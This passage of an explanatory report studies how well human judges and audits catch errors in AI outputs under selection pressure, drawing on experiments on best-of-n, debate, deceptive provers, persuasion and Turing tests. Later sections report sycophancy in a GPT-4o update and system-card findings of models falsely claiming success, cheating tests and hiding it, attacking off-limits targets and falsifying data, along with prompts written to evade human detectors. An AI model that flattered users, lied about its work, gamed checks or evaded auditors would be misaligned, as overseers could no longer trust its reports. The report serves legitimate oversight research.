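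The theorem is too general because it covers any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose that, ranked by score, the bottom 50% of answers are wrong, the next 49% are right, the next 0.99% are wrong but convincing, and the top 0.01% are right. Best-of-n then picks a right answer 49% of the time at n = 1, 93% at n = 6, 5% at n = 470 and 63% at n = 10,000. The result does hold if true quality rises and then falls as the score increases, which may be common in practice.

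In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy agree with true quality except among its highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. Reversing it for just the top 5% was enough to make best-of-n overshoot. They also tested a milder version that chooses randomly among the n outputs, favouring higher scores, instead of always taking the highest. From about n = 50, it did 10% better than best-of-n.

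They repeated the exercise with proxies trained on the preferences of AlpacaRM, a reward model others had trained on human preferences. Again, no person judged the outputs. In some runs quality rose and then fell, while in others the proxy conflicted with true quality throughout and the best choice was not to select at all. Their method for finding the best n needs a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true scores, so it requires a judge that is already trustworthy.

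### Best-of-n next to a quantilizer

Best-of-n and a quantilizer with q = 1/n have the same maximum multiplier, n, but the quantilizer applies it to everything above the cut, while best-of-n reaches it only at the very top of the score range. The table shows where their outputs come from when n = 100, assuming no ties.

| Part of the score range | Best-of-100 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
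| Top 0.1% | 9.5% | 10% |
| Rest of the top 1% | 54% | 90% |
| Everything below | 37% | 0% |

The two methods are almost equally risky when the error is very rare and at the top of the range. If convincing errors fill the whole top 1%, the quantilizer produces only convincing errors, while best-of-100 still draws 37% of its outputs from below the top 1%. Best-of-n is therefore the milder method at q = 1/n, and its KL divergence is lower by almost 1.

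The comparison changes if the developer matches the KL divergence instead. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a divergence of 2.3, about the same as best-of-27. Best-of-27 makes a rare top-scoring error up to 27 times as likely, compared with 10 times for the quantilizer, but its average score percentile is slightly higher, at 96.4 instead of 95. A developer who worries about rare, very convincing errors should prefer the quantilizer at equal divergence.

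A simple way to approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is to draw 1,000 outputs, keep the ten with the highest scores and choose one of them at random. Drawing 10,000 outputs and keeping 100 gives a more accurate estimate of the cutoff for the top 1% without making the selection stronger. With best-of-n, the same increase in draws multiplies the maximum risk by ten.

### How much selection the ratings can support

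A reward model knows only as much about quality as its ratings reveal. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much selection a given number of ratings can justify. In their simplified model, the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If K is the allowed KL divergence and M the number of pairwise comparisons, the gain in true quality is at most

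σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K limits how far the system can move, and the part with M how well it can know where to go. Once K exceeds the logarithm, stronger selection can't raise the limit.

Their experiment used 1,000 prompts and up to 300 comparisons for each, with no answer compared twice. If ratings on one prompt gave no information about the others, p would be 1/1,000 and the logarithm would be log(601), or 6.4, which corresponds to a quantilizer with q of about 1/600. This makes sense because the comparisons cover at most 600 answers per prompt, and the ratings could not justify picking a better answer than the best of those.

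A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the ratings used to train proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It also implies that when the number of ratings is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising that number roughly to the fourth power, from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. Collecting more of the same ratings is therefore unlikely to solve over-optimization.

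### One adviser or two opponents

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave human judges help with the QuALITY reading questions that Wen and colleagues later used. The judges couldn't see the story. In one condition, a single AI adviser argued for one of two answers, which was wrong half the time. In the other, two AI debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The advisers and debaters could read the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched it exactly.

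Every argument had already been selected from 16 versions the system generated. GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story, picked the one it predicted a judge would find most persuasive, so the selection pressure resembled best-of-16 for approval.

| Help for the judge | Human accuracy | Model judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

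Thirty people took part in the training, and the 21 who passed the screening made 953 judgments in the final test, on 47 questions each. Debate had a clear advantage when judges read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and a weaker one when they could question the models (p = 0.048). Judges with a single adviser did badly mainly when the adviser had the wrong answer.

Human judges saw only the best-of-16 arguments, so their results compare types of help at one strength of selection. Khan and colleagues varied the strength with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. When the judge heard from one adviser, stronger selection made it less accurate, because persuasiveness increased more for advisers arguing for the wrong answer than for those arguing for the right one. With two debaters, the judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because the one arguing for the right answer improved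 more.

The same pressure therefore had opposite effects, depending on whether anyone could contradict a false claim. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for correct answers, so a lone adviser had more room to improve at defending wrong ones. Selecting from more than 16 versions did not make GPT-4-Turbo any more persuasive, although the run with 32 also used a more random sampling setting.

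### Correct solutions that people can't check

Selecting for correctness doesn't always make errors easier to catch. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems under several rewards. People then had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct.

For some of the training, a much smaller model acted as verifier. In each round, the researchers trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained the larger model to convince the verifier, rewarding it for doing so with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and with incorrect solutions in a "sneaky" role. The next round's verifier was trained on solutions from both roles.

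| What training rewarded | Model's accuracy | How well people judged the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | Highest | Got worse and slower |
| Correct and convincing | Rose, but stayed below the first | Improved, ending about level with the untrained model |
| Wrong and convincing | Low by design | Got worse in later rounds |
| Convincing only | Eventually fell below 20% | No significant change |

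The results in the last two rows come from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues consider flawed, so they are only suggestive. In the sneaky role, early solutions had several obvious mistakes. Later ones were mostly sound but had a single subtle flaw, such as a phrase translated into the wrong equation.

The first row counts against the idea that an audit stays reliable as long as the score doesn't depend on the judge's approval. The reward came from an answer key, but solutions still grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable. Nothing in the reward favoured solutions that a person could follow, so training drifted away from them. People's accuracy fell most on the problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where there are the most errors for an audit to catch.

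Kirchner and colleagues report overall accuracy, which falls both when judges approve wrong solutions and when they reject correct ones. Part of the fall may therefore come from judges rejecting many correct solutions that they couldn't follow in 45 seconds. The 1/q limit would also make a quantilizer less prone to this drift.

Training for checkability prevented the loss of readability but lowered accuracy somewhat. The verifier had to be the right size. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the larger model's computing power made training unstable, and one of equal size never became robust. The method also needs correct answers for the verifier to learn from, so it suits mathematics much better than the fuzzy safety research that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

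### Persuasion in large numbers

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured persuasion and accuracy together on a much larger scale. In three experiments with 76,977 participants, they tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27%. Both had a larger effect than making the model larger or tailoring arguments to the person. The researchers attribute the gains to the models' ability to find and use a lot of information quickly. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also systematically made the models' claims less accurate.

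This is strong evidence that pressure to persuade can reduce accuracy when the audience is real people. The experiments didn't directly measure how often people missed errors, because participants were forming opinions on political issues, not checking each claim. Someone might change their mind because of ten true claims and disbelieve an eleventh that is false. Unlike Khan's debates, the experiments also had no second model with the same information to object.

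### Debate against a good adviser

Khan's single adviser was wrong half the time, but a modern model that chose its own answer would usually be right, so the comparison makes debate look better than it might in practice. *Confirmation bias* (2025) ran two studies of people working with AI models and found no overall advantage from its methods of assistance. It also found no public test with human judges in which any oversight method beat consulting a modern frontier model that chooses its own position.

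In Khan's results, the best model judge answered 92.5% of questions correctly when it could see the story. A person who accepted all of the model's answers would therefore be more accurate than the people who judged debates, who were right 88% of the time. But an audit is meant to catch errors, and that person would never catch any.

Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions and gets 75 wrong. If judges who read a debate correctly assess 88% of the right answers and 88% of the wrong ones, they catch 66 of the 75 errors and miss 9. They also reject 111 correct answers. Of the 823 answers they approve, 1.1% are wrong, compared with 7.5% before judging. A judge who is less accurate than the model can therefore still be a useful filter, though many correct answers are lost.

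Other tests of debate with human judges show smaller benefits. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), so more than 40% of verdicts were still wrong. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that result has a p-value of 1.0 and provides no real support. Debate did not help weaker AI judges.

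In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. With debate, they were right 70.1% of the time, while language models playing people with similar backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. Khan and colleagues had found the opposite, with people much more accurate than models. Simulated judges can therefore be better or worse than the people they replace, so audit designers shouldn't assume that results from one kind of judge carry over to the other.

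### The strength at which approval and correctness part

None of these experiments asked people to judge outputs at many levels of selection and then checked their verdicts against the truth. The simulated experiments all indicate that no single value of n is safe for every system, because the turning point depends on how many ratings the reward model learned from and on its errors, especially those on its highest-scoring outputs.

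Even if a developer knew where correctness peaks, they would not know from that when the audit starts to weaken. The earlier example of 10,000 answers shows why. Judges gave 370 answers the top rating, including 90 convincing errors, and rejected only the 2,900 clumsy errors. Suppose the developer now uses best-of-n on these ratings, breaking ties at random.

| n | Wrong answers | Errors that judges miss | Errors left in what judges approve |
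|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 10.3% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 4.2% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| 16 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 64 | 22.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Accuracy rises until n = 4 and then falls, the same pattern Gao and colleagues observed. But missed errors increase as soon as n rises above 1. At n = 4, judges catch only a sixth of the remaining errors, down from 97% at n = 1. An organization that audits every answer therefore does best without selection.

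A developer who can get some outputs reliably fact-checked can estimate such a table before choosing n. The fact-checks should cover the whole score range, including the top 0.1%, which supplies 63% of the outputs of best-of-1,000. With enough checks in each part of the range, the developer can weight the results by n × u^(n−1) to calculate the error rate for any n without a separate experiment. The developer can then compare the fact-checks with the ordinary judge's verdicts on the same outputs to see which errors an audit would miss.

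### Help that the score doesn't contain

Judges benefit most from help that adds information missing from the selection score. In Khan's experiment, the model that selected the arguments had no access to the story, so it could favor a false account that sounded good. The opposing debater had access to the story and an incentive to point out what was false. The program that checked quotations gave judges a second kind of independent information, which eloquence could not change.

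Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was least accurate when debaters could only make arguments, most accurate when they could only present quotations, and in between when they could do both. The arguments helped the side with the wrong answer, presumably because that side could use them to give a misleading interpretation of genuine text.

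People who could question the debaters were no more accurate than people who read a finished transcript. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo raised accuracy by about 4 points in debates but slightly lowered it with a single adviser. Voting reduces random mistakes, which helps when the judge is right more often than not, but it doesn't help when a false claim convinces the judge every time.

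Judges' confidence was more useful. In debates that people read as finished transcripts, discarding every verdict given with less than 75% confidence left Khan and colleagues with 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. An organization could send the other 35% to someone who has read the source.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invented problems. A judge can check a critique that points to a specific line of code or passage, but one that only sounds severe may persuade the judge to reject good work. Judging in hindsight, as in the shopping experiments, avoids this problem but requires an outcome that appears soon enough and does no lasting harm.

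Developers may want to use help that works well for judges as a training signal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* studies a setup in which a weaker judge reads a debate and the judge's verdict becomes the reward for a stronger model. The verdict would then no longer be independent of the score. Khan's results give some reason for optimism, since selecting debaters for persuasiveness made the model judge more accurate. But that selection used at most 32 draws, with verified quotations and models that already tended towards honesty, and training can apply far more pressure.

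## Detection studies: can people tell imitated behaviour from the real thing?

In the debate and mathematics experiments, judges decided whether an answer was correct. An organization auditing an imitator instead asks its judges whether a person would have produced the output. The closest experiments to such an audit are Turing tests and studies of whether readers recognize machine-written text.

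In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) used Turing's original arrangement. Each judge chatted by text with two hidden partners for five minutes, knowing that one was a person and the other a program, and then decided which was the person. The participants were 126 students and 158 people recruited online.

The researchers gave the models one of two prompts. The first only told the model that it was in a Turing test. The second also gave it a character to play. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes this character as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and slang. A later run with 205 new participants allowed fifteen minutes. The table shows how often judges picked each model as the human.

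| Model | 5 minutes, no character | 5 minutes, with character | 15 minutes, with character |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 38% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 59% |

Judges took ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for a human in 23% of five-minute conversations and 17% of fifteen-minute ones. They mostly made small talk, and tended to think their partners were human if they made small typos, didn't know things and answered informally. Students were slightly better at identifying the human than online participants were. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests this was because they could ask each other about things they shared, such as the campus.

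### More human than the humans

A perfect copy of a person would score 50% in this test, because the two partners would behave alike on average and no preference of the judge's could favour either one. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so they were distinguishing it from people rather well but misidentifying which was which. Always choosing the partner the judge rejected would have found the human 73% of the time.

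GPT-4.5 scored 14 points below a perfect copy's score when it wasn't prompted to play a character, and 23 points above when it was. By this measure, the prompt made GPT-4.5 easier to distinguish from people but brought LLaMa closer to them, from 12 points below to 6 above.

A score well above 50% therefore suggests that something, in this case a prompt, has pushed the outputs towards what judges expect of people and away from what people do. Judges mistake some real participants for machines because they are formal or well informed. A model that always plays a casual, slightly ignorant young person doesn't give judges those reasons to call it a machine. The real participants may also have been unusually dull to talk to, but even then the model was not behaving like them.

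When the judge talks to only one partner, the benchmark is how often judges recognise real people as human. In Jones and Bergen's earlier *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), judges did so 67% of the time, and they mistook GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time. They were only slightly able to tell the two apart. If half the partners had been people, a partner judged to be human would have had about a 55% chance of being human.

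Auditors often read logs instead of asking questions. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of judgement in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* by giving people transcripts of Turing tests. These readers, too, judged GPT-4 to be human more often than they did the real people.

### Selecting text for the cues people trust

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, used selection to make machine-written text more convincing, whereas the Turing tests used a prompt. In six experiments, 4,600 people read short self-descriptions of the kind found in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings, and said which ones a machine had written. In the three main experiments they were right 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for accuracy didn't help, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right.

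But the readers agreed with one another slightly more than chance would predict, so they weren't guessing at random. They were using the same cues, many of which were wrong.

| Feature of the text | What readers took it to mean | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | Machine | Machine |
| Repetition | Machine | Machine |
| Grammatical errors | Machine | Human |
| Long words, unusual word pairs | Machine | Human |
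| First-person speech, family topics | Human | Neither |

Jakesch and colleagues got better results when they asked other people only whether each text was nonsensical or repetitive. They called a text machine-written if at least a third of its raters said yes, and this rule was right 58.8% of the time. Audit designers might therefore do better to ask judges about particular faults than to ask whether a text seems human.

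The researchers then trained classifiers to predict the readers' verdicts and used them to select machine-written texts that were likely to seem human. New readers called 65.7% of the selected texts human, compared with 51.6% of ordinary machine-written texts and 51.7% of human-written texts. Among professional profiles, they called 71% of the selected texts human.

The two kinds of classifier that Jakesch and colleagues describe correctly predicted an individual reader's verdict only about 58% of the time. That was still accurate enough for selection, which needs to be right only on average. A developer who trains a reward model on audit verdicts could have a much better predictor.

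The result also gives a minimum for how far the selected texts had moved from human writing. Any judge would pass texts from two identical distributions at the same rate, so a gap of 14 percentage points means that the total variation distance between the distributions is at least 0.14. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. Before selection, there was no gap in the readers' verdicts.

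An organization that knew only that its imitator's pass rate had risen from 52% to 66% would probably conclude that the imitator had improved. It could avoid this mistake by mixing real human outputs into the audit without telling the judges. A faithful imitator should pass about as often as the people do, so a rate above or below theirs is a warning.

### Readers who know how machines write

Some people are far better than others at recognising machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked freelancers to read English non-fiction articles. Half came from newspapers and magazines, and a language model wrote the other half from the same headlines. Four freelancers who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, caught 57% of the machine-written articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones,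 and they were nearly as confident as the good judges.

Five others, who used language models heavily for writing and editing, judged 300 articles in five batches without training or feedback. For the last batch, Russell and colleagues tried to fool them. The researchers paid the five to list the clues they looked for, then gave the list to OpenAI's o1-pro and told it to write articles that would get past a reader using those clues.

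| Judge | Machine articles caught, all batches | Human articles wrongly flagged, all batches | Machine articles caught when written to evade them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 100% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 93.3% |
| Majority vote | 99.3% | 0% | 100% |

Overall, individual judges were right 79% to 96% of the time, averaging 91%. Their majority vote was wrong on one article in 300. An earlier batch, in which a model paraphrased its own articles, was no harder for the judges.

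This is the best evidence that people can recognize good imitations. It also shows why an organization shouldn't rely on one person to do it. Judge 3 treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used plenty of both. The other judges looked for different signs, such as stilted quotations or a lack of flow. At the rates in the last column, a majority vote would miss only about 3% of the evasive articles if the judges' mistakes were independent, even though Judge 3 missed them all.

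The attempt at evasion was fairly mild, though. The model had a list of clues and a single prompt, and nobody generated many versions and kept those that fooled the judges. Such selection would favour articles that exploit blind spots shared by at least three judges. The group was also small, and the articles were short and professionally edited.

The good judges differ from the others in their familiarity with language models. Both groups know how people write, but the heavy users also know that language models overuse words like "testament" and "crucial". One heavy user noticed how often the names Emily and Sarah appeared, though neither is suspicious in a single article. About 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet articles contained at least one of the two names.

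The ability to recognize machine writing by its vocabulary is less useful in an audit than it sounds. All of an imitator's outputs are machine-made, so a judge with this ability could flag nearly every one for harmless word choices. The organization would still have to find out which outputs differ from human behaviour in a way that matters.

### Tests with newer models

In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran a Turing test in Finnish. They expected the model to do badly because Finnish text is scarce in training data and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that 17 of the 36 judges correctly identified the human, 16 chose ChatGPT 5.2 and 3 were undecided. The judges had no time limit, and the games lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

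Bergen had said of the earlier tests that models can seem human but may not be able to work out for themselves how to do it. In the Finnish test, the model read the instructions for human participants and then wrote its own role prompt. The researchers added only a rule that its replies should be about as long as the human's. This is some evidence that newer models no longer need a person to design the character.

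The model passed the test if judges did not do significantly better than chance, an easy standard to meet with 36 games. If we leave out the undecided, the judges' true success rate could plausibly be between about 35% and 67%.

The judges' accuracy varied with the reasons they gave. When they relied on language, especially colloquial Finnish, wrong verdicts outnumbered right ones by about 35 per hundred verdicts. When they relied on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, right verdicts outnumbered wrong ones by 14 per hundred. Questions about the known limits of language models may have worked better still, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. These categories are rough, since the two researchers initially disagreed about how to classify 39% of the cases.

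Informality also misled Judge 3 in Russell's experiment, and Jakesch's readers took contractions as a sign of a person. Models can easily write informally, so a judge who trusts this cue is easy to optimize against. Insiders may have better cues. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model used the slang but couldn't convincingly discuss fear or the discipline of training.

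In *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues set the harder task of imitating one particular person. They built a system from ten years of one author's messages and tested it on that author's friends and colleagues. Judges picked the system over a friend impersonating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result is distinguishable from chance.

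A system that passes as a particular person in a ten-minute chat may still make different decisions from that person. Wellyanto and colleagues cite 19 studies of "digital twins", models built from a person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' responses correlated at only 0.20 with the person's own. They also cite a test in which people who knew the person being imitated caught imitations that fooled strangers. Strangers may therefore be the wrong people to audit a system meant to copy a particular expert.

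In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models held group discussions in which everyone was also a judge. The participants mistook some models for people but could identify some of the people.

Machine judges have improved faster. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked language models whether a person or an AI had supplied a text's ideas, and which had written its prose. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o got both answers right 27% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The best current models got both right 91% of the time. Machine text evidently still contains detectable traces, including many that ordinary readers miss. An auditor could use such a model to find them, as long as developers don't also train the imitator to evade it.

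### Plausible actions at the wrong rate

The Emilys and Sarahs are examples of a fault that no single output reveals. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, explain why human judges overlook it. To tell as accurately as possible whether a person or a model wrote a sentence, a judge needs to know how likely each was to write it, and should answer "model" if the model's probability is higher. People have a fair idea of how likely a person is to write a sentence, but they usually don't know how likely the model is to write it.

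Suppose people are equally likely to give any of a thousand good replies, while a model has memorized one and always gives it. A judge who sees one reply at a time passes the model every time, because the reply is something a person would say.

Hashimoto and colleagues measured this effect. They had twenty people rate how typical each sentence was, and used the average rating to approximate the probability that a human would write it. On Reddit comments, such ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of a sentence's actual frequency. The researchers then tested how well a simple classifier could separate human from machine sentences, first using the ratings alone and then adding the model's own probabilities. They also varied the model's temperature, a setting that makes the model favour likely words more strongly when it is lower. The accuracies below are calculated from their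 scores.

| Task and temperature | Human ratings alone | Ratings plus model probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines, 1.0 | 71% | 73.5% |
| News headlines, 0.7 | 54% | 87% |
| Online chat, 1.0 | 72% | 72% |
| Online chat, 0.7 | 54% | 75.5% |

Lowering the temperature made the machine's sentences almost impossible to tell from human ones by their ratings. In the full comparison, however, the model's output was further from human writing, because the model had stopped producing much of what people write. The texts chosen for Jakesch's readers were likewise more convincing but less faithful to human writing.

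The researchers conclude that human evaluation suits models that developers sample from directly, because those models kept their variety in every task. This is mildly encouraging for auditing an imitator before selection. But the researchers used only 100 human and 100 machine sentences per test, far too few to check the probability of rare actions.

Suppose human clerks at a shop's refund desk give a refund without checking the receipt one time in 10,000. An imitator of those clerks does it one time in 100, but is otherwise accurate. A judge who reviews 1,000 of the imitator's decisions will find about ten unchecked refunds. Each looks like a mistake by a busy clerk, which real clerks do sometimes make, so the judge passes all ten.

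Even the best possible judge would be right only 50.5% of the time when shown one decision at a time, half from clerks and half from the imitator, because 99% of the imitator's decisions contain no clue about who made them. An imitator could therefore score almost perfectly in a Turing test while taking some action a hundred times as often as the clerks do.

Counting unchecked refunds works far better. Real clerks would give two or more in 1,000 decisions only about 0.5% of the time, so finding ten is overwhelming evidence of a fault. But somebody has to look at the decisions together, know roughly how often clerks give unchecked refunds, and think to count them. That last step is hard when the same fault takes many forms, such as a skipped signature or an unexplained discount.

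An auditor could ask people how typical each action is, then look for actions to which the imitator assigns a much higher probability than the ratings suggest. The unchecked refund should stand out, even though the imitator's overall score would be nearly perfect. Nobody seems to have tested whether people can rate the frequency of rare actions as well as they rate Reddit comments.

Selection can magnify this copying error like any other. If the score rewards fast service, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could issue only unchecked refunds. A judge could review a hundred of them, one at a time, and still find each to be something a clerk might do.

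### From conversation to consequential decisions

The refund desk example is invented because nearly all the detection studies are about text and conversation. An embarrassing reply in a Turing test harms nobody, but a quantilizer might be choosing suppliers or moving money, where mistakes could do harm. Judges would need to know how people behave in those jobs, and experience with casual conversation would do little to prepare them.

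The studies also tried to make outputs look human directly, through a character prompt, a classifier trained on readers' verdicts or instructions to evade detection. Selecting for a separate goal, such as savings, could make outputs look less human if the best actions are unusual, or it could leave them looking ordinary, as with the office ventilation. None of the studies ranked imitated actions by an unrelated score and then asked people which ones a human had taken.

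Most of these studies also showed judges roughly equal numbers of machine and human outputs, whereas dangerous faults should be much rarer. Suppose one output in 1,000 is faulty, and judges spot faults as well as Russell's five heavy users spotted machine text in their first batch, when they caught 93% of it and wrongly flagged 4% of human articles. The judges would then flag about 43 sound outputs for each real fault they found. The five users' majority vote wrongly flagged none of 150 human articles, but with a sample that size the true rate could still be 2%, which would mean about 20 false alarms for every faulty output.

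## Deployed systems and expert review

AI companies already combine several kinds of check before releasing a model, and the checks sometimes disagree. The companies' accounts are useful evidence about real systems, but they rarely include experiments that isolate a cause. The developers trained these systems with reinforcement learning, not quantilization, so the 1/q limit on how much more common an error can become does not apply.

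### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to an earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

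The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and reports no test of the same update without the user ratings. The new reward may have been the main cause, or it may have mattered only in combination with the other changes.

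The checks before launch mostly gave good results. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users liked it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions of a product. But these tests usually measure, among other things, the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that training had just begun to reward. A model trained to get more thumbs-ups should do well on that measure whether or not its answers have improved. The tests also measure side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, but these too mainly reflect what users like.

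OpenAI's experts also talked to the model before launch, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because the users who tested it had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode is evidence both for and against relying on human judgement, because users' approval was misleading but testers, who had a different task, noticed that something was wrong. The testers knew OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy, and they were presumably less easily swayed by a model that agreed with them than someone asking about a personal problem would be.

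It's harder to say how much weight a tester's unease deserves, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers flag 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would flag 8 bad ones and 18 good ones. A flagged update would have a 31% chance of being bad, compared with 3% for an unflagged one. That would justify a closer look, but blocking every flagged update would stop more than two good ones for each bad one.

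Within two days of the release, OpenAI could see from its monitoring, which included user feedback, that the model wasn't behaving as intended. OpenAI doesn't say which signals were decisive. The small test may have missed the problem because one flattering answer can seem harmless, like the single unchecked refund in the earlier example, while the pattern becomes obvious over many conversations.

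OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception and poor reliability, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

### Claims of success on impossible tasks

OpenAI couldn't check GPT-4o's flattery against an answer key. Developers can check for false reports of success by giving a model an impossible task, since any claim to have completed it must be false.

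Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task before its release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model lied about completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 took no deceptive actions on Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour, so the increase may be specific to this kind of task. The results don't show which part of training caused the increase.

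Bowkis and colleagues cite this figure alongside 45% for Claude Opus 4.7, but that number, from Anthropic's system card, measures attempts to cheat the tests that decide whether a program works. A model can cheat on a test and admit it, or lie about the result without cheating, so comparing the two figures doesn't establish which model is more honest. Anthropic's rate also fell to 12.5% when a prompt told Opus 4.7 not to cheat.

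Most real tasks are possible, so the share of false claims that users see should be much lower. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 tasks are impossible. The model correctly reports completing the other 900 and falsely claims success on 29 of the impossible ones, so about 3% of its 929 claims are false. If it falsely claimed success on 7% of the impossible tasks, as GPT-5.4 did, the share would be 0.8%. A person checking the claims would have to find 29 false ones among 900 true ones, which is harder than judging a task they know to be impossible.

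Cheating can also make measurements of a model's abilities unreliable. METR, a research organization, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time it takes a person, before a model fails at it too often. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, than by any other publicly tested model. Sol exploited flaws in the testing software, extracted answers it wasn't meant to see and tried to hide what it had done. Depending on how METR treated the cheating, its estimate ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, and it considered none of these values reliable.

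### Newer models and lower rates

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports much better behaviour, but it doesn't include a new result for Apollo's impossible programming task to compare with the 29%. In OpenAI's own test of misleading reports about coding work, Sol's rate was four times Astra's at the highest reasoning setting. Sol also failed ten times as often as Astra to disclose that a search tool was unavailable.

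The table compares some of the results. Each row is a different test, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| What the test counted | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about finishing an impossible programming task | GPT-5.4: 7% | GPT-5.5: 29% |
| Attacking a planted, off-limits target during very hard hacking tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 55.4% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Falsifying data labels in a simulated research task | GPT-5.6 Sol: 36% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.17% |
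| OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.2% | GPT-6 Astra: 4.2% |

The last row comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and appears to measure false claims about the model's own abilities. The announcement gives 48% instead of 55.4% for Sol's attacks on the planted target, without explaining the difference.

OpenAI ran the closest newer equivalent of Anthropic's test of cheating. It chose especially difficult hacking problems and hid a second copy of the answer in the surrounding test system, where a model could steal it with some effort. Astra never tried to steal the answer. It solved the assigned problem 1.3% of the time.

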